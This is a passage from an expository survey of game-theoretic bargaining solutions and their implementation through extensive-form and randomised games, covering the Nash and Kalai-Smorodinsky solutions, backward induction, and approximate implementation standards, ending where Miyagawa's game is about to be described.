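# Implementing bargaining solutions through randomised games: subgame perfect outcomes and approximate implementation

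## Bargaining problems and games solved from the end

A bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties can both gain from an agreement but rank the possible agreements differently. An employer and a union face one when they settle wages, as do two governments when they negotiate a tariff. Some game theorists look for a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one agreement for every bargaining problem, and judge the rule by its general properties. Others specify a game's moves and payoffs and work out what self-interested players would do. Implementation combines these approaches by designing games whose equilibrium outcomes are the ones a given solution prescribes.

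In most games that economists have designed to implement bargaining solutions, players make offers that the other side accepts or rejects. *Random Extensive Form Games and its Application to Bargaining* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2015) instead studies games without offers, in which players move through a branching diagram with random payoffs at its end points. In some versions, chance also decides which player moves at each point. If the diagram is large and its random structure is of the right kind, play will very likely end close to one particular efficient agreement.

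### The bargaining set and the standard axioms

The usual model of bargaining comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In one of its examples, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Bill owns five items, including a book, and Jack owns four, including a pen. Each man attaches a number, his utility, to every item. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, so both men gain by swapping them. Each possible swap is a point in the plane whose coordinates are Bill's gain and Jack's gain.

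The bargaining set C is the set of payoff pairs the two players could reach by agreement. The disagreement point d is the pair they get if they fail to agree. For Bill and Jack it is (0, 0), since each man then keeps what he has. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement needs the consent of both players, whereas either player can bring about d alone.

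Nash assumed that C is convex because the players may agree to a lottery. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Nash's utilities measure attitudes to gambles, so each man values a coin toss between two swaps at the average of their utilities to him, which puts the coin toss halfway along the line between them. These utilities have no natural zero or unit, so if u represents a person's preferences, au + b does too for any positive a.

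A solution could in principle pick any point of C. Arieli and Babichenko call a solution standard if it satisfies three axioms:

- **Pareto efficiency.** No other point of C is better for one player without being worse for the other. The points with this property form the efficient frontier.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same after the players trade places, the solution gives them equal payoffs.
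- **Invariance to rescaling.** If someone re-expresses a player's utility in different units, or with a different zero, the chosen payoffs change in the same way and the underlying agreement stays put.

The third axiom is more restrictive than it may seem. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 without a deal. A rule that equalises the two gains selects t = 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoff numbers doesn't change its preferences, but the same rule then selects t = 2/3, so it violates the axiom.

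*Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) treats the three axioms as minimal requirements for any reasonable solution, and few dispute that a good agreement should satisfy them. It is less certain that real negotiators will reach an efficient agreement. In *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, Vartiainen (2012) accepts that efficiency is an intuitive outcome of negotiation but asks which procedure would produce it when each player wants a larger share.

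### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Many different rules satisfy all three axioms. The two best known are the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Write u₁ and u₂ for the players' payoffs and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs. The Nash solution is the point of C, among those that leave neither player below d, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

For Bill and Jack, the maximum lies at a corner of the set, where Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

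The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from each player's best possible payoff. Let a₁ be the most that Player 1 can get in any agreement that leaves neither player below d, and define a₂ likewise for Player 2. The pair (a₁, a₂) is the ideal point, and it usually lies outside C. The solution is the efficient point at which

(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂),

so that both players get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. On a graph, it is where the straight line from d to the ideal point leaves C.

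The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ on the set with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0, 1) and disagreement point (0, 0). The efficient frontier has two straight pieces that meet at (1, 0.8). On the flatter piece, u₂ = 1 − 0.2u₁, and the product u₁u₂ rises up to u₁ = 1. On the steeper piece, u₂ = 1.6 − 0.8u₁, and the product falls from u₁ = 1 onwards. The Nash solution is therefore (1, 0.8). The ideal point is (2, 1), so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies on the line u₂ = u₁/2. This line meets the steeper piece where 0.5u₁ = 1.6 − 0.8u₁, so the solution is (16/13, 8/13), or about (1.23, 0.62). Each player gets about 62% of their best payoff.

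Both answers are efficient, and both formulas are symmetric and don't depend on the units of utility. They differ because of a fourth axiom, which later writers call contraction independence. Nash required that if the players would choose some agreement from a large set, and the set then shrinks without losing that agreement, they should still choose it. Together with the other three axioms, this forces his solution. In the example, dividing Player 2's utility by 0.8 changes the corners to (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.25). No point of this set has u₁ + u₂ above 2, so the set fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution must be (1, 1). The smaller set still contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence that is its solution too. Undoing the change of units gives (1, 0.8).

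Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the three standard axioms but replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity condition. These four axioms also leave exactly one solution. Monotonicity requires that if the set of possible agreements grows and the opponent's best payoff stays the same, a player should not end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this condition. If the bargaining set has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (16/13, 8/13) and (0, 1), both solutions pick (16/13, 8/13). Adding the agreement (1, 0.8), along with the lotteries it makes possible, changes neither player's best payoff, but the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.8), reducing Player 1's payoff from about 1.23 to 1.

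The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has its own awkward feature, which is that removing agreements it did not choose can change its choice. If we remove from the full set every agreement that gives Player 1 more than 1.25, the old choice of (1.23, 0.62) remains available, but the ideal point falls to (1.25, 1) and the solution moves to (1, 0.8). It is debatable whether this is a defect. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) recalls Luce and Raiffa's objection that some contractions fall on one player, and that the choice should then shift in the other's favour. The contraction here is an example, since it removes only agreements that were very good for Player 1.

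Both solutions also depend on the disagreement point d. If Player 1 could secure a payoff of 1 without an agreement, so that d = (1, 0), each formula would give (1.5, 0.4) in the same set. Arieli and Babichenko define a bargaining problem by C alone, with no disagreement point. The random-extensive-form (REF) solution they derive from their games is still standard, but the three axioms do not determine which efficient point it gives.

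### Game trees and backward induction

A game tree is a branching diagram of possible moves. Play begins at a starting node, and one player chooses a branch at each node until play reaches a leaf, an end point with a payoff for each player. The depth of the tree is the number of moves from the start to a leaf. In a game with perfect information, every player knows all earlier moves when choosing. A player's strategy specifies a choice at every node that player controls, including nodes that following the strategy rules out.

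Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use a small market game to explain why those unreached nodes matter. A competitor decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent firm gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent chooses between a price war, which gives both firms 0, and cooperation, which gives both 2. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, and this game has two. In one, the competitor enters and the incumbent cooperates. In the other, the competitor stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. The second is an equilibrium only because the incumbent never has to carry out its plan. If the competitor did enter, the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 2 by cooperating.

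Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring the strategies to be mutual best replies from every point of the game onward, even points that play would not reach. In the market game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is entry followed by cooperation.

Backward induction finds a subgame perfect equilibrium by solving the game tree from the leaves up. At each node that is one move from the end, one picks the branch that is best for the player who moves there and replaces the node with the payoffs at the end of that branch. This makes the tree one move shorter, and the process repeats until only the starting node remains.

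Osborne and Rubinstein show that strategies found by backward induction form a subgame perfect equilibrium in any tree where play always ends. Backward induction ensures that no player can gain by changing a choice at one node, so the proof has to rule out gains from changing several choices together. Suppose some combination of changes helps a player, and take one with as few changes as possible. Consider a changed node with no further changes below it. After that node, play follows the original strategies, so changing the choice there back leaves the player no worse off. The remaining changes still help, but there is one fewer of them, which is a contradiction. Osborne and Rubinstein also prove the converse, that backward induction finds every subgame perfect equilibrium of such a game.

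When no player is indifferent between any two leaves, the game has exactly one subgame perfect outcome. Each player who moves at a last decision node has a single best branch. Replacing each of these nodes with the leaf chosen there gives a shorter tree whose payoffs all come from the original leaves, so it has no ties either. The same step then applies again, until one leaf is left. *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2026) gives a weaker sufficient condition: for any two leaves, the player who moves where the paths to them split must not be indifferent between them.

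Ties between payoffs can produce equilibria with different outcomes. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, one player proposes a division of two indivisible units, and both players get nothing if the other refuses. The responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of zero, so there is one subgame perfect equilibrium in which he would accept it and the proposer takes both units, and another in which he would refuse it and she offers him one. In Arieli and Babichenko's games, the payoffs at the leaves are drawn at random from a continuous range, so two equal payoffs for the same player have probability zero, and the equilibrium is unique with probability one.

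A game's only subgame perfect equilibrium can be inefficient. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and continuing costs the mover $1 and gives the other player $2. With three turns each, both would end up with $3 if they always continued. But the last mover does better by stopping, so the player before does too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move, where the first player stops and both get nothing. Backward induction therefore doesn't guarantee efficiency, so if a random game tree leads to an efficient agreement, the structure of the tree must be responsible. Osborne and Rubinstein report, however, that players in experiments tend not to stop immediately.

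Backward induction is also open to a theoretical objection. It fits players who treat any unexpected move as a slip and expect faultless play from then on, and Battigalli considers the assumptions behind this questionable. Players might instead read a surprising move as part of a sensible plan, and so might choose different strategies. For finite games that meet his no-ties condition, however, he states a theorem that this other way of reasoning leads to the same leaf of the game tree. A designer who wants a game to produce an agreement cares about which leaf the players reach, so the dispute matters less here than elsewhere in game theory.

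### Who moves where

One example is a tree of depth two. Its left branch leads to a choice between the payoff pairs (3, 1) and (1, 4), and its right branch to a choice between (2, 2) and (4, 0).

Suppose Player 2 moves first and Player 1 moves last. Player 1 would take (3, 1) on the left and (4, 0) on the right. Player 2 prefers 1 to 0, so he goes left and the outcome is (3, 1). If the order is reversed, Player 2 would take (1, 4) on the left and (2, 2) on the right. Player 1 prefers 2 to 1, so she goes right and the outcome is (2, 2). Each player does better here by moving last.

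Nothing requires the same player to control both of the lower nodes. With three nodes and two players there are eight ways to assign control, and backward induction gives these outcomes:

| First node | Left node | Right node | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Player 1 | Player 1 | (4, 0) |
| Player 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 | (3, 1) |
| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | (4, 0) |
| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 2 | (2, 2) |
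| Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 1 | (3, 1) |
| Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | (2, 2) |
| Player 2 | Player 2 | Player 1 | (1, 4) |
| Player 2 | Player 2 | Player 2 | (1, 4) |

The payoffs at the leaves are the same in every row, yet each of the four leaves is the outcome in two of them. If a fair coin decided who controls each node, and the players saw the results before they began, each leaf would be the outcome with probability 1/4. If the players took turns, the outcome would be certain. Arieli and Babichenko use this difference by keeping the random payoffs and varying the rule that assigns nodes to players, from strict turns to fair coins to a mixture of the two.

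## What it means to implement a solution exactly or approximately

### The Nash program

Axioms specify which agreement a solution picks, but not how two self-interested people would reach it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) modelled the steps of a negotiation as moves in a game, and found that the outcome was the same point his axioms select. He acknowledged that no game could include every device that bargainers use. He thought the theorist should simplify the negotiation while still letting each player use the essential strength of his position.

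Economists now call the search for such games the Nash program. It connects cooperative game theory, which studies solutions and their axioms, with non-cooperative game theory, which studies moves and equilibria. Nash regarded the two approaches as complementary, and took their agreement as a sign that his solution suits more situations than his negotiation game covers. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, adds that different solutions require different procedures, so economists can learn from each game what kind of negotiation leads to its solution.

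### One set of rules for unknown preferences

Someone who knows the bargaining set and the disagreement point can calculate the Nash solution and, with enough authority, impose it. The designer in implementation theory can't do this because she doesn't know the players' preferences. She can only fix a game form, which specifies the strategies open to each player and the physical outcome of every combination of strategies. The players' preferences turn the game form into a game, and the same game form has to work whatever those preferences are.

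Under the standard definition in *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002), a game form implements a rule if its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the rule prescribes, whatever the players' preferences. Every equilibrium must therefore produce an outcome the rule prescribes. Suppose three players each report everyone's preferences, and the designer ignores a single dissenter. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium because no player can change the result alone, but for the same reason it is also an equilibrium for all three to make the same false report.

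If players may settle on any Nash equilibrium, this definition is very hard to meet. Vartiainen (2011), in *Mechanism Design view to the Nash Program*, considers two players who divide a pie of size 1, where x is Player 1's share. If each player values a share at its size, the Nash solution is x = 1/2. If a game form has an equilibrium with this outcome, Player 1 cannot raise her average share above 1/2 by deviating from that equilibrium.

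Now suppose that pie beyond the first third gives Player 1 only a tenth as much utility as before. This makes her more averse to risk, so she is still unwilling to give up a certain half for any gamble she could reach by deviating. The old strategies therefore remain an equilibrium and still lead to 1/2. But the Nash solution has moved to 1/3, because pie beyond that point is now worth much more to Player 2 than to her. No game form can implement the Nash solution in both cases.

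The Nash solution fails here because it violates Maskin monotonicity, which requires a rule to keep prescribing an outcome after preferences change, as long as that outcome doesn't fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. Vartiainen also shows that any efficient and symmetric solution that meets this condition would have to coincide with the Nash solution. Since the Nash solution violates it, no efficient and symmetric solution, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, can meet it.

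One option is to use a stricter notion of equilibrium. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that games played in stages can implement far more rules if players follow only subgame perfect equilibria, and several games of offers implement standard bargaining solutions exactly under this restriction. The other option is to implement a solution approximately, accepting some error.

### Five standards of success

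Economists use "approximate implementation" in several senses. To distinguish them, let θ be the players' preferences and f(θ) the outcome that the solution prescribes. Let δ be the largest acceptable distance from f(θ), and η the largest acceptable probability that the outcome is farther than δ from f(θ).

- **Exact implementation.** There is one game form such that, for every θ, it has an equilibrium and all its equilibrium outcomes equal f(θ).
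- **Limit implementation.** There is a family of game forms with a friction s, such as the cost of delay. For every θ and every δ > 0, there is a threshold such that, whenever s is below it, an equilibrium exists and all equilibrium outcomes lie within δ of f(θ).
- **Virtual implementation.** For every δ > 0, there is a game form such that, for every θ, its only equilibrium outcome is a lottery within δ of f(θ).
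- **Correctness in expectation.** There is a game form such that, for every θ, the average of its equilibrium outcome is f(θ).
- **High-probability implementation.** For every θ, every δ > 0 and every η > 0, there is a way of drawing a game at random such that, with probability at least 1 − η, the equilibrium outcome of the game drawn lies within δ of f(θ).

The table uses the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1 as the target to show what kind of error each standard permits, although a designer could reach this target by simply imposing an equal split. As before, x is Player 1's share of a pie, and both players value a share at its size.

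| Standard | Example | Average x | Chance that x is within 0.05 of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | x is always 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Limit | Player 1 makes the first offer, and each round of delay costs a tenth of the pie | 0.526 | 1 |
| Virtual | x is 1/2 with probability 0.99, and otherwise a uniform draw from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.991 |
| In expectation only | A fair coin gives one player the whole pie | 0.5 | 0 |
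| High probability | A deep random game tree with slightly biased coins | Near 0.5 | Near 1 |

The limit example is a game of offers in which the first proposer gets 1/(2 − s) when each round of delay shrinks the pie by a fraction s. Her share is about 0.526 when s is 0.1 and 0.503 when s is 0.01. The error is small and predictable, and it always favours the first proposer. A designer who doesn't know θ may not know how small the friction has to be, because the threshold can depend on θ.

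The fair coin gives each player half on average, but every outcome is 1/2 away from the midpoint, the largest error possible. Risk-neutral players are indifferent between the coin and an equal split before the toss, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

A lottery that is correct in expectation may never produce the target outcome, depending on where the target lies in the bargaining set. In the set with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0, 1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (16/13, 8/13), lies partway along an edge. A lottery that gives (1, 0.8) with probability 10/13 and (2, 0) with probability 3/13 has this average but never produces it. The Nash solution, (1, 0.8), is a corner and can't be an average of other points in the set, so any lottery over the set with that average must give (1, 0.8) every time.

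Arieli and Babichenko aim for the high-probability standard. Chance enters only before play, and the players see the resulting game before they move. If all the coins are fair, the outcome is uniformly distributed on the interval from 0 to 1, however deep the tree is. Its average is 1/2, but it falls within 0.05 of 1/2 with probability only 1/10. If the coins instead slightly favour each player at alternate levels, the outcome of a deep tree is close to a single point with high probability, and this point approaches 1/2 as the bias shrinks. To meet a given δ and η, the designer must first choose a small enough bias and then a large enough depth.

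High-probability implementation also keeps the average close to the target. An outcome between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1/2 away from the midpoint, so if it lies within δ of the midpoint with probability at least 1 − η, its average lies within δ + η/2 of the midpoint. The reverse is false, because a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 has the midpoint as its average, but its outcome is always 1/2 away from it.

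### How virtual implementation works

Hitoshi Matsushima (1988) and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen (*Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, 1991) introduced virtual implementation. Virtual implementation allows the designer to choose a different game form for each level of accuracy, but each game form must achieve its level of accuracy for all possible preferences.

The distance here is between lotteries, which Maskin and Sjostrom treat as lists of probabilities over a finite set of alternatives. They measure the straight-line distance between two such lists. Under this measure, a lottery that gives a share of 1/2 with probability 0.99 is close to a guaranteed 1/2, even though it will occasionally produce something very different. But a guaranteed share of 0.51 is as far from a guaranteed 1/2 as any lottery can be, if both shares are among the alternatives. A virtual implementation therefore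 usually gives exactly the right outcome but occasionally a very wrong one, whereas a limit implementation may always be slightly wrong.

The designer can use a small chance of a bad outcome to rule out unwanted equilibria. In Vartiainen's version for the pie, the designer carries out the solution with probability 1 − p, and with probability p draws Player 1's share uniformly from 0 to 1. Suppose the designer lets the earlier Player 1, who cares little about pie beyond the first third, replace the uniform draw with a guaranteed share of 0.45. If she valued a share at its size, she would decline, since the draw gives her 0.5 on average. Because she is risk-averse, she accepts: the guaranteed share is worth about 0.345 to her and the draw only 0.3. This gives her a reason to abandon the strategies that led to 1/2, so they are no longer an equilibrium when the Nash solution is 1/3.

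The same idea works for any two possible utility functions that represent different preferences, because they rank some pair of lotteries differently. The designer can build that comparison into the part of the game that affects the outcome with probability p, and make p as small as she likes. Vartiainen concludes that a game form can virtually implement any solution for the pie that always leaves both players with something.

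Sen and Abreu find that every rule can be virtually implemented when there are at least three players, under mild restrictions on preferences. In two-player problems, which include the bargaining problems here, some rules cannot be virtually implemented, but a simple condition separates them from those that can.

Many of these results rely on artificial games. In Vartiainen's construction, the players announce whole numbers along with their other messages, and the player with the higher number wins some of their disputes. Such a dispute can't be an equilibrium because the loser could always have named a higher number. Vartiainen himself calls the device "unreasonable". *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Jain and Lombardi, 2023) avoids infinite games of this kind under a restriction on preferences, but its result is for more than three players.

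Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, also show that a finite game tree with perfect information can virtually implement almost any rule that prescribes a single outcome. A carefully designed tree was therefore already known to be able to come close to a chosen target. Arieli and Babichenko ask how much of that design is necessary by drawing the payoffs at the leaves at random.

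### A mechanism for the Mas-Colell bargaining set

In *Implementing the Mas-Colell Bargaining Set*, Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra say that their mechanism "approximately implements" its target, but they mean something different from both virtual and high-probability implementation. They study an economy in which people trade goods they already own. The Mas-Colell bargaining set is a set of allocations of these goods and is unrelated to the bargaining set C.

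An objection to an allocation is a plan by some group to redistribute its own goods so that it does better. A counterobjection is a rival plan by a second group that improves on the first plan for anyone in both groups, and on the original allocation for the second group's other members. The Mas-Colell bargaining set contains the efficient allocations that leave nobody worse off than without trade and for which every objection has a counterobjection.

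The mechanism turns these objections and counterobjections into moves over three periods:

1. Everyone names an allocation and an order of play. If the allocations differ, the game ends, and the player who comes last in the combined order loses some goods. If they match, that allocation becomes the status quo.
2. The first player in the order proposes a plan to a group. Members of the group can accept it, reject it or bring back the status quo. People outside the group can accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the proposer decides in the next period whether to go ahead.
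3. If someone rejects the plan, that player makes a counterproposal in the second period, and gets nothing if a member of the new group refuses it. If all of them accept, the player decides in the third period whether to carry it out or return to the status quo.

The mechanism works because players discount later payoffs slightly. Without discounting, players might accept a counterproposal that makes none of them better off, because they are indifferent. The threat of such a counterproposal could deter a valid objection and so protect an allocation outside the target set. With discounting, players who would otherwise be indifferent refuse the counterproposal because delay reduces the value of their payoffs.

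Serrano and Vohra prove that every allocation in the Mas-Colell bargaining set is a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome once the discount factor is close enough to 1, where players lose little from delay. They also prove that if a sequence of equilibrium outcomes converges as the discount factor approaches 1, its limit is in the set or on its boundary. The boundary has to be included because the set doesn't always contain all its limit points.

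This is limit implementation, adapted to a target with many points. The mechanism uses no lotteries, and nobody draws the game at random. The designer knows what goods people own but not their utility functions, so the same rules have to work for many preferences. The mechanism never allocates more goods than exist, even when players depart from equilibrium.

### Does a game built for one known problem count?

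Many games in the Nash program do not meet this last standard because their players propose payoffs. The set of possible payoffs depends on the players' preferences, so the rules change whenever the preferences do. For example, *An Exact Non-cooperative Support for the Sequential Raiffa Solution* (Trockel, 2009) defines a separate game for each bargaining problem.

Bergin and Duggan, in *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*, argue that this makes the task too easy. If theorists can tailor the game to a known problem without restriction, they can find one that produces any given solution. In a simple example from Serrano, each player names a payoff pair that the solution prescribes. They get that pair if they all name the same one, and something bad otherwise. If the solution prescribes a single pair, the players have nothing to decide. Serrano accepts that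 such a game is useless for understanding a solution, because it works equally well for every solution.

Bergin and Duggan would instead describe physical outcomes and preferences separately, and require one game form for all the preferences under consideration. They accept Serrano's earlier argument that theorists can sometimes translate the old games into this form. If a group can only redistribute its own private goods, players can propose those redistributions instead of payoffs. The translation can fail when one group's actions affect people outside it. In their example, a tailored game produces the core, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by acting alone, but no game form implements the core in Nash or subgame perfect equilibrium.

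Serrano responds by treating the Nash program as part of implementation theory and recommending rules that refer to outcomes wherever possible. This rules out some well-known solutions. In the tariff example, doubling the European Union's payoff numbers changed the egalitarian solution, which is the tariff that equalises the two sides' gains. Nobody's preferences had changed, so the players would behave the same way in any fixed game form, and the outcome would not change. Serrano makes this point about games designed for the egalitarian solution. The same point also gives a practical justification for the axiom of invariance to rescaling.

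Others argue that the two fields differ because implementation theory needs a planner and the Nash program does not. Serrano is unconvinced, since a group can design its own rules, and Nash himself assumed "a sort of umpire" who would enforce the negotiators' commitments. But Serrano hesitates to call these games "foundations" of a solution, because the details of a particular game tree seem to him less robust than a set of axioms.

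It is less clear how many existing games can meet the stricter standard. In *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, Duman and Trockel (2016) modify a well-known game of offers so that it gives the Nash solution exactly. They conclude that the modified game implements the solution only in very rare cases, where the designer can rule out almost all preferences in advance.

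Arieli and Babichenko describe their demands on the designer as minimal, because she only has to draw outcomes uniformly from C. But C is a set of payoffs, so she has to know the players' utilities up to a choice of units, which is more than implementation theory usually assumes she knows. If only the units change, the same draw still works, because a uniform distribution remains uniform after rescaling. Changes in attitudes to risk are more of a problem. Suppose the designer instead fills the leaves with randomly drawn shares of a pie. Backward induction depends only on how each player ranks the leaves, and both versions of Player 1 prefer a larger share to a smaller one, so they would end up with the same share, although the Nash solution gives one of them 1/2 and the other 1/3.

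## Games of offers that reach a solution exactly

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions depend on the players' attitudes to risk, which the designer of a game doesn't know. But if she includes lotteries in the rules, those attitudes will affect how the players play. Several game theorists have used this idea to build short games whose only subgame perfect outcome is exactly the intended solution.

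### Lotteries as a measure of utility

Each player's utility can be scaled so that disagreement is worth 0 and the player's favourite agreement, among those that leave the other player no worse off than disagreement, is worth 1. A lottery that gives the player this favourite with probability p, and disagreement otherwise, is then worth p. This holds whatever the player's attitude to risk, so a designer knows the lottery's normalised utility without knowing the player's utility function.

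Suppose again that the players divide a pie of size 1 and Player 1 receives x. She values her share at x, and Player 2 values his at √(1 − x). He is risk-averse, since he values half the pie at about 0.71 and an even chance of the whole pie at only 0.5. If the rules let him reject an offer and instead receive the whole pie with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, he will accept any share of at least 0.36, because √0.36 = 0.6. A risk-neutral player would accept only a share of at least 0.6. The designer writes the same rule in both cases, and the player's preferences determine which shares he accepts.

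Kıbrıs calculates both standard solutions for a tariff negotiation with these same payoffs. In terms of the pie, the Nash solution gives Player 1 a share of 2/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about 0.62.

The designer must know which agreements are possible and be able to run lotteries and enforce disagreement. The players must know much more. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) explains that this literature assumes the players have complete information about each other's preferences.

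### Bidding for the right to propose

In *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (1984), Hervé Moulin makes the players bid in probabilities. Serrano describes the game for two players:

1. Both players name a probability at the same time. The higher bid wins, and Player 1 wins a tie.
2. The winner proposes an agreement.
3. The loser accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it.
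4. After a rejection, the loser gets to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with probability p, where p is the winning bid. Otherwise the players get disagreement.

A higher bid makes a player more likely to propose, but it gives the opponent a better alternative to accepting. Backward induction shows where these effects balance. A player who receives the final offer gets nothing by refusing it, so the player who makes it takes the whole pie. Rejecting the winner's proposal is therefore worth p to the loser and nothing to the winner, so the winner does best to propose an agreement worth exactly p to the loser and keep the rest.

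If Player 1 wins with a bid of p, she offers Player 2 a share of p², which is worth p to him, and keeps 1 − p². If Player 2 wins, he offers her a share of p and keeps 1 − p, which is worth √(1 − p) to him. Player 1 would rather win than lose at p if 1 − p² > p, and Player 2 would if √(1 − p) > p. These conditions are equivalent and hold when p is below about 0.618.

Suppose the winning bid were 0.4. The loser would get a payoff of 0.4, but could have got about 0.84 as Player 1 or 0.77 as Player 2 by bidding slightly more. If the winning bid were 0.8, the winner would get only 0.36 as Player 1 or about 0.45 as Player 2, and would do better by bidding less. In equilibrium, both players bid 0.618. Player 1 wins the tie and proposes to keep 0.618 of the pie, and Player 2 accepts the other 0.382, which is also worth 0.618 to him. Each player gets the same fraction of their best payoff, as the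 Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires.

The same argument works for other bargaining sets, because a bid of p guarantees the loser a fraction p of their best payoff. The winner gets the same fraction of their own best payoff only at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The player who rejects makes an offer that the other player can refuse. Letting that player impose an agreement instead might seem simpler, but Goel and Krishnaswamy explain that it would be risky, because the agreement could be worse for the other player than disagreement. A designer who doesn't know the players' preferences couldn't rule out such agreements in advance.

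They also point out that Moulin, and those who extended his approach, assume that each player's favourite agreement leaves the others no better off than disagreement would. This is natural when people divide a pie, since everyone's favourite is to have all of it, but less natural when two friends choose a film and each would rather see the other's favourite than stay at home.

### A game for the Nash solution

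In *A social choice rule and its implementation in perfect equilibrium* (Howard, 1992), the target is the Nash solution. Howard's game does not need the assumption about favourite agreements. With two players, it takes the following form:

1. Player 1 names an agreement y.
2. Player 2 names an agreement x and a probability p.
3. With probability 1 − p, the game ends in disagreement. With probability p, it continues.
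4. Player 1 chooses either x or a lottery that gives y with probability p and disagreement otherwise.

Player 2 offers x, and Player 1 rejects it by choosing the lottery that gives her y with probability p. The probability that the game continues until her choice is also p.

To solve the game for the pie, let t be Player 1's share in y and s her share in x. At the last move, x is worth s to her and the lottery is worth pt, so she accepts x if s is at least pt.

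Player 2 would like p to be high, because the game is then less likely to end early. But a higher p also makes Player 1's lottery more attractive. If he offers her s, and s is no more than t, the highest p at which she still accepts is s/t. His expected payoff is then

(s/t) × √(1 − s).

Player 1 has already fixed t, so Player 2 chooses s to maximise s√(1 − s). This is the product of the two players' payoffs from x, so he maximises the Nash product purely out of self-interest. The product rises until s = 2/3 and then falls. If t is at least 2/3, he therefore offers her 2/3 and sets p to 2/(3t). If t is lower, he offers her t and sets p to 1. Offering more than t would only reduce his share, and letting her take the lottery could never get him more than √(1 − t), which he can get by offering t with p = 1.

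Player 1 anticipates all this when she names y. The table gives the result of four possible choices.

| Player 1's share in y | Share Player 2 offers her | p | Player 1's expected payoff | Player 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.556 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.385 |

If Player 1 names less than 2/3, she gets only what she named. If she names more, Player 2 still offers her 2/3 but makes the game more likely to break down, so her expected payoff is 4/(9t), which falls as t rises. Her best choice is therefore t = 2/3. Player 2 then offers the same division with p = 1, so there is no lottery. Player 1 accepts, and the outcome is the Nash solution.

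Both uses of p are necessary. If the game could not break down at the third step, Player 2 would set p to 0, making Player 1's lottery worthless, and keep the whole pie. If she could choose y for certain at the last step, she would claim the whole pie and he could not stop her.

Player 1 is indifferent between x and the lottery when p = s/t, and the solution requires her to choose x. Suppose she chose the lottery instead whenever she was indifferent. If she had named the whole pie, Player 2 would want to offer her as little above pt as possible, but there is no smallest amount above pt, so he would have no best reply. She therefore can't break ties this way in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

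The game reaches the agreement that maximises the product of the players' utilities without requiring them to state those utilities. This is possible because the Nash solution can also be defined by preferences over lotteries. An agreement x* is the Nash solution if, whenever one player prefers another agreement with probability p to x* for certain, the other player prefers x* with probability p to that other agreement for certain. For example, suppose Player 1 receives 2/3 in the Nash solution. Player 1 prefers a share of 0.8 with probability p to the certain 2/3 only if p is above 0.833. For any such p, receiving the Nash division with probability p is worth more than 0.48 to Player 2, while the certain share of 0.2 he would get under the alternative is worth about 0.45.

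The game is short and uses only physical agreements and probabilities, but it doesn't look much like ordinary bargaining. Negotiators rarely choose the probability that talks will collapse, and they would need an outsider to enforce that probability.

### One family of games for many solutions

The games of Moulin and Howard each implement a single solution, while *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) uses one design to implement many. Let v₁ and v₂ be the players' normalised utilities, and let W(v₁, v₂) be a continuous function that the designer wants to maximise. W must rise when both utilities rise, and it must be quasi-concave, which means that the utility pairs at or above any given level of W form a convex set. Maximising v₁ × v₂ gives the Nash solution, maximising the smaller of the two utilities gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and maximising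 v₁ + v₂ gives the relative utilitarian solution.

The game has four stages:

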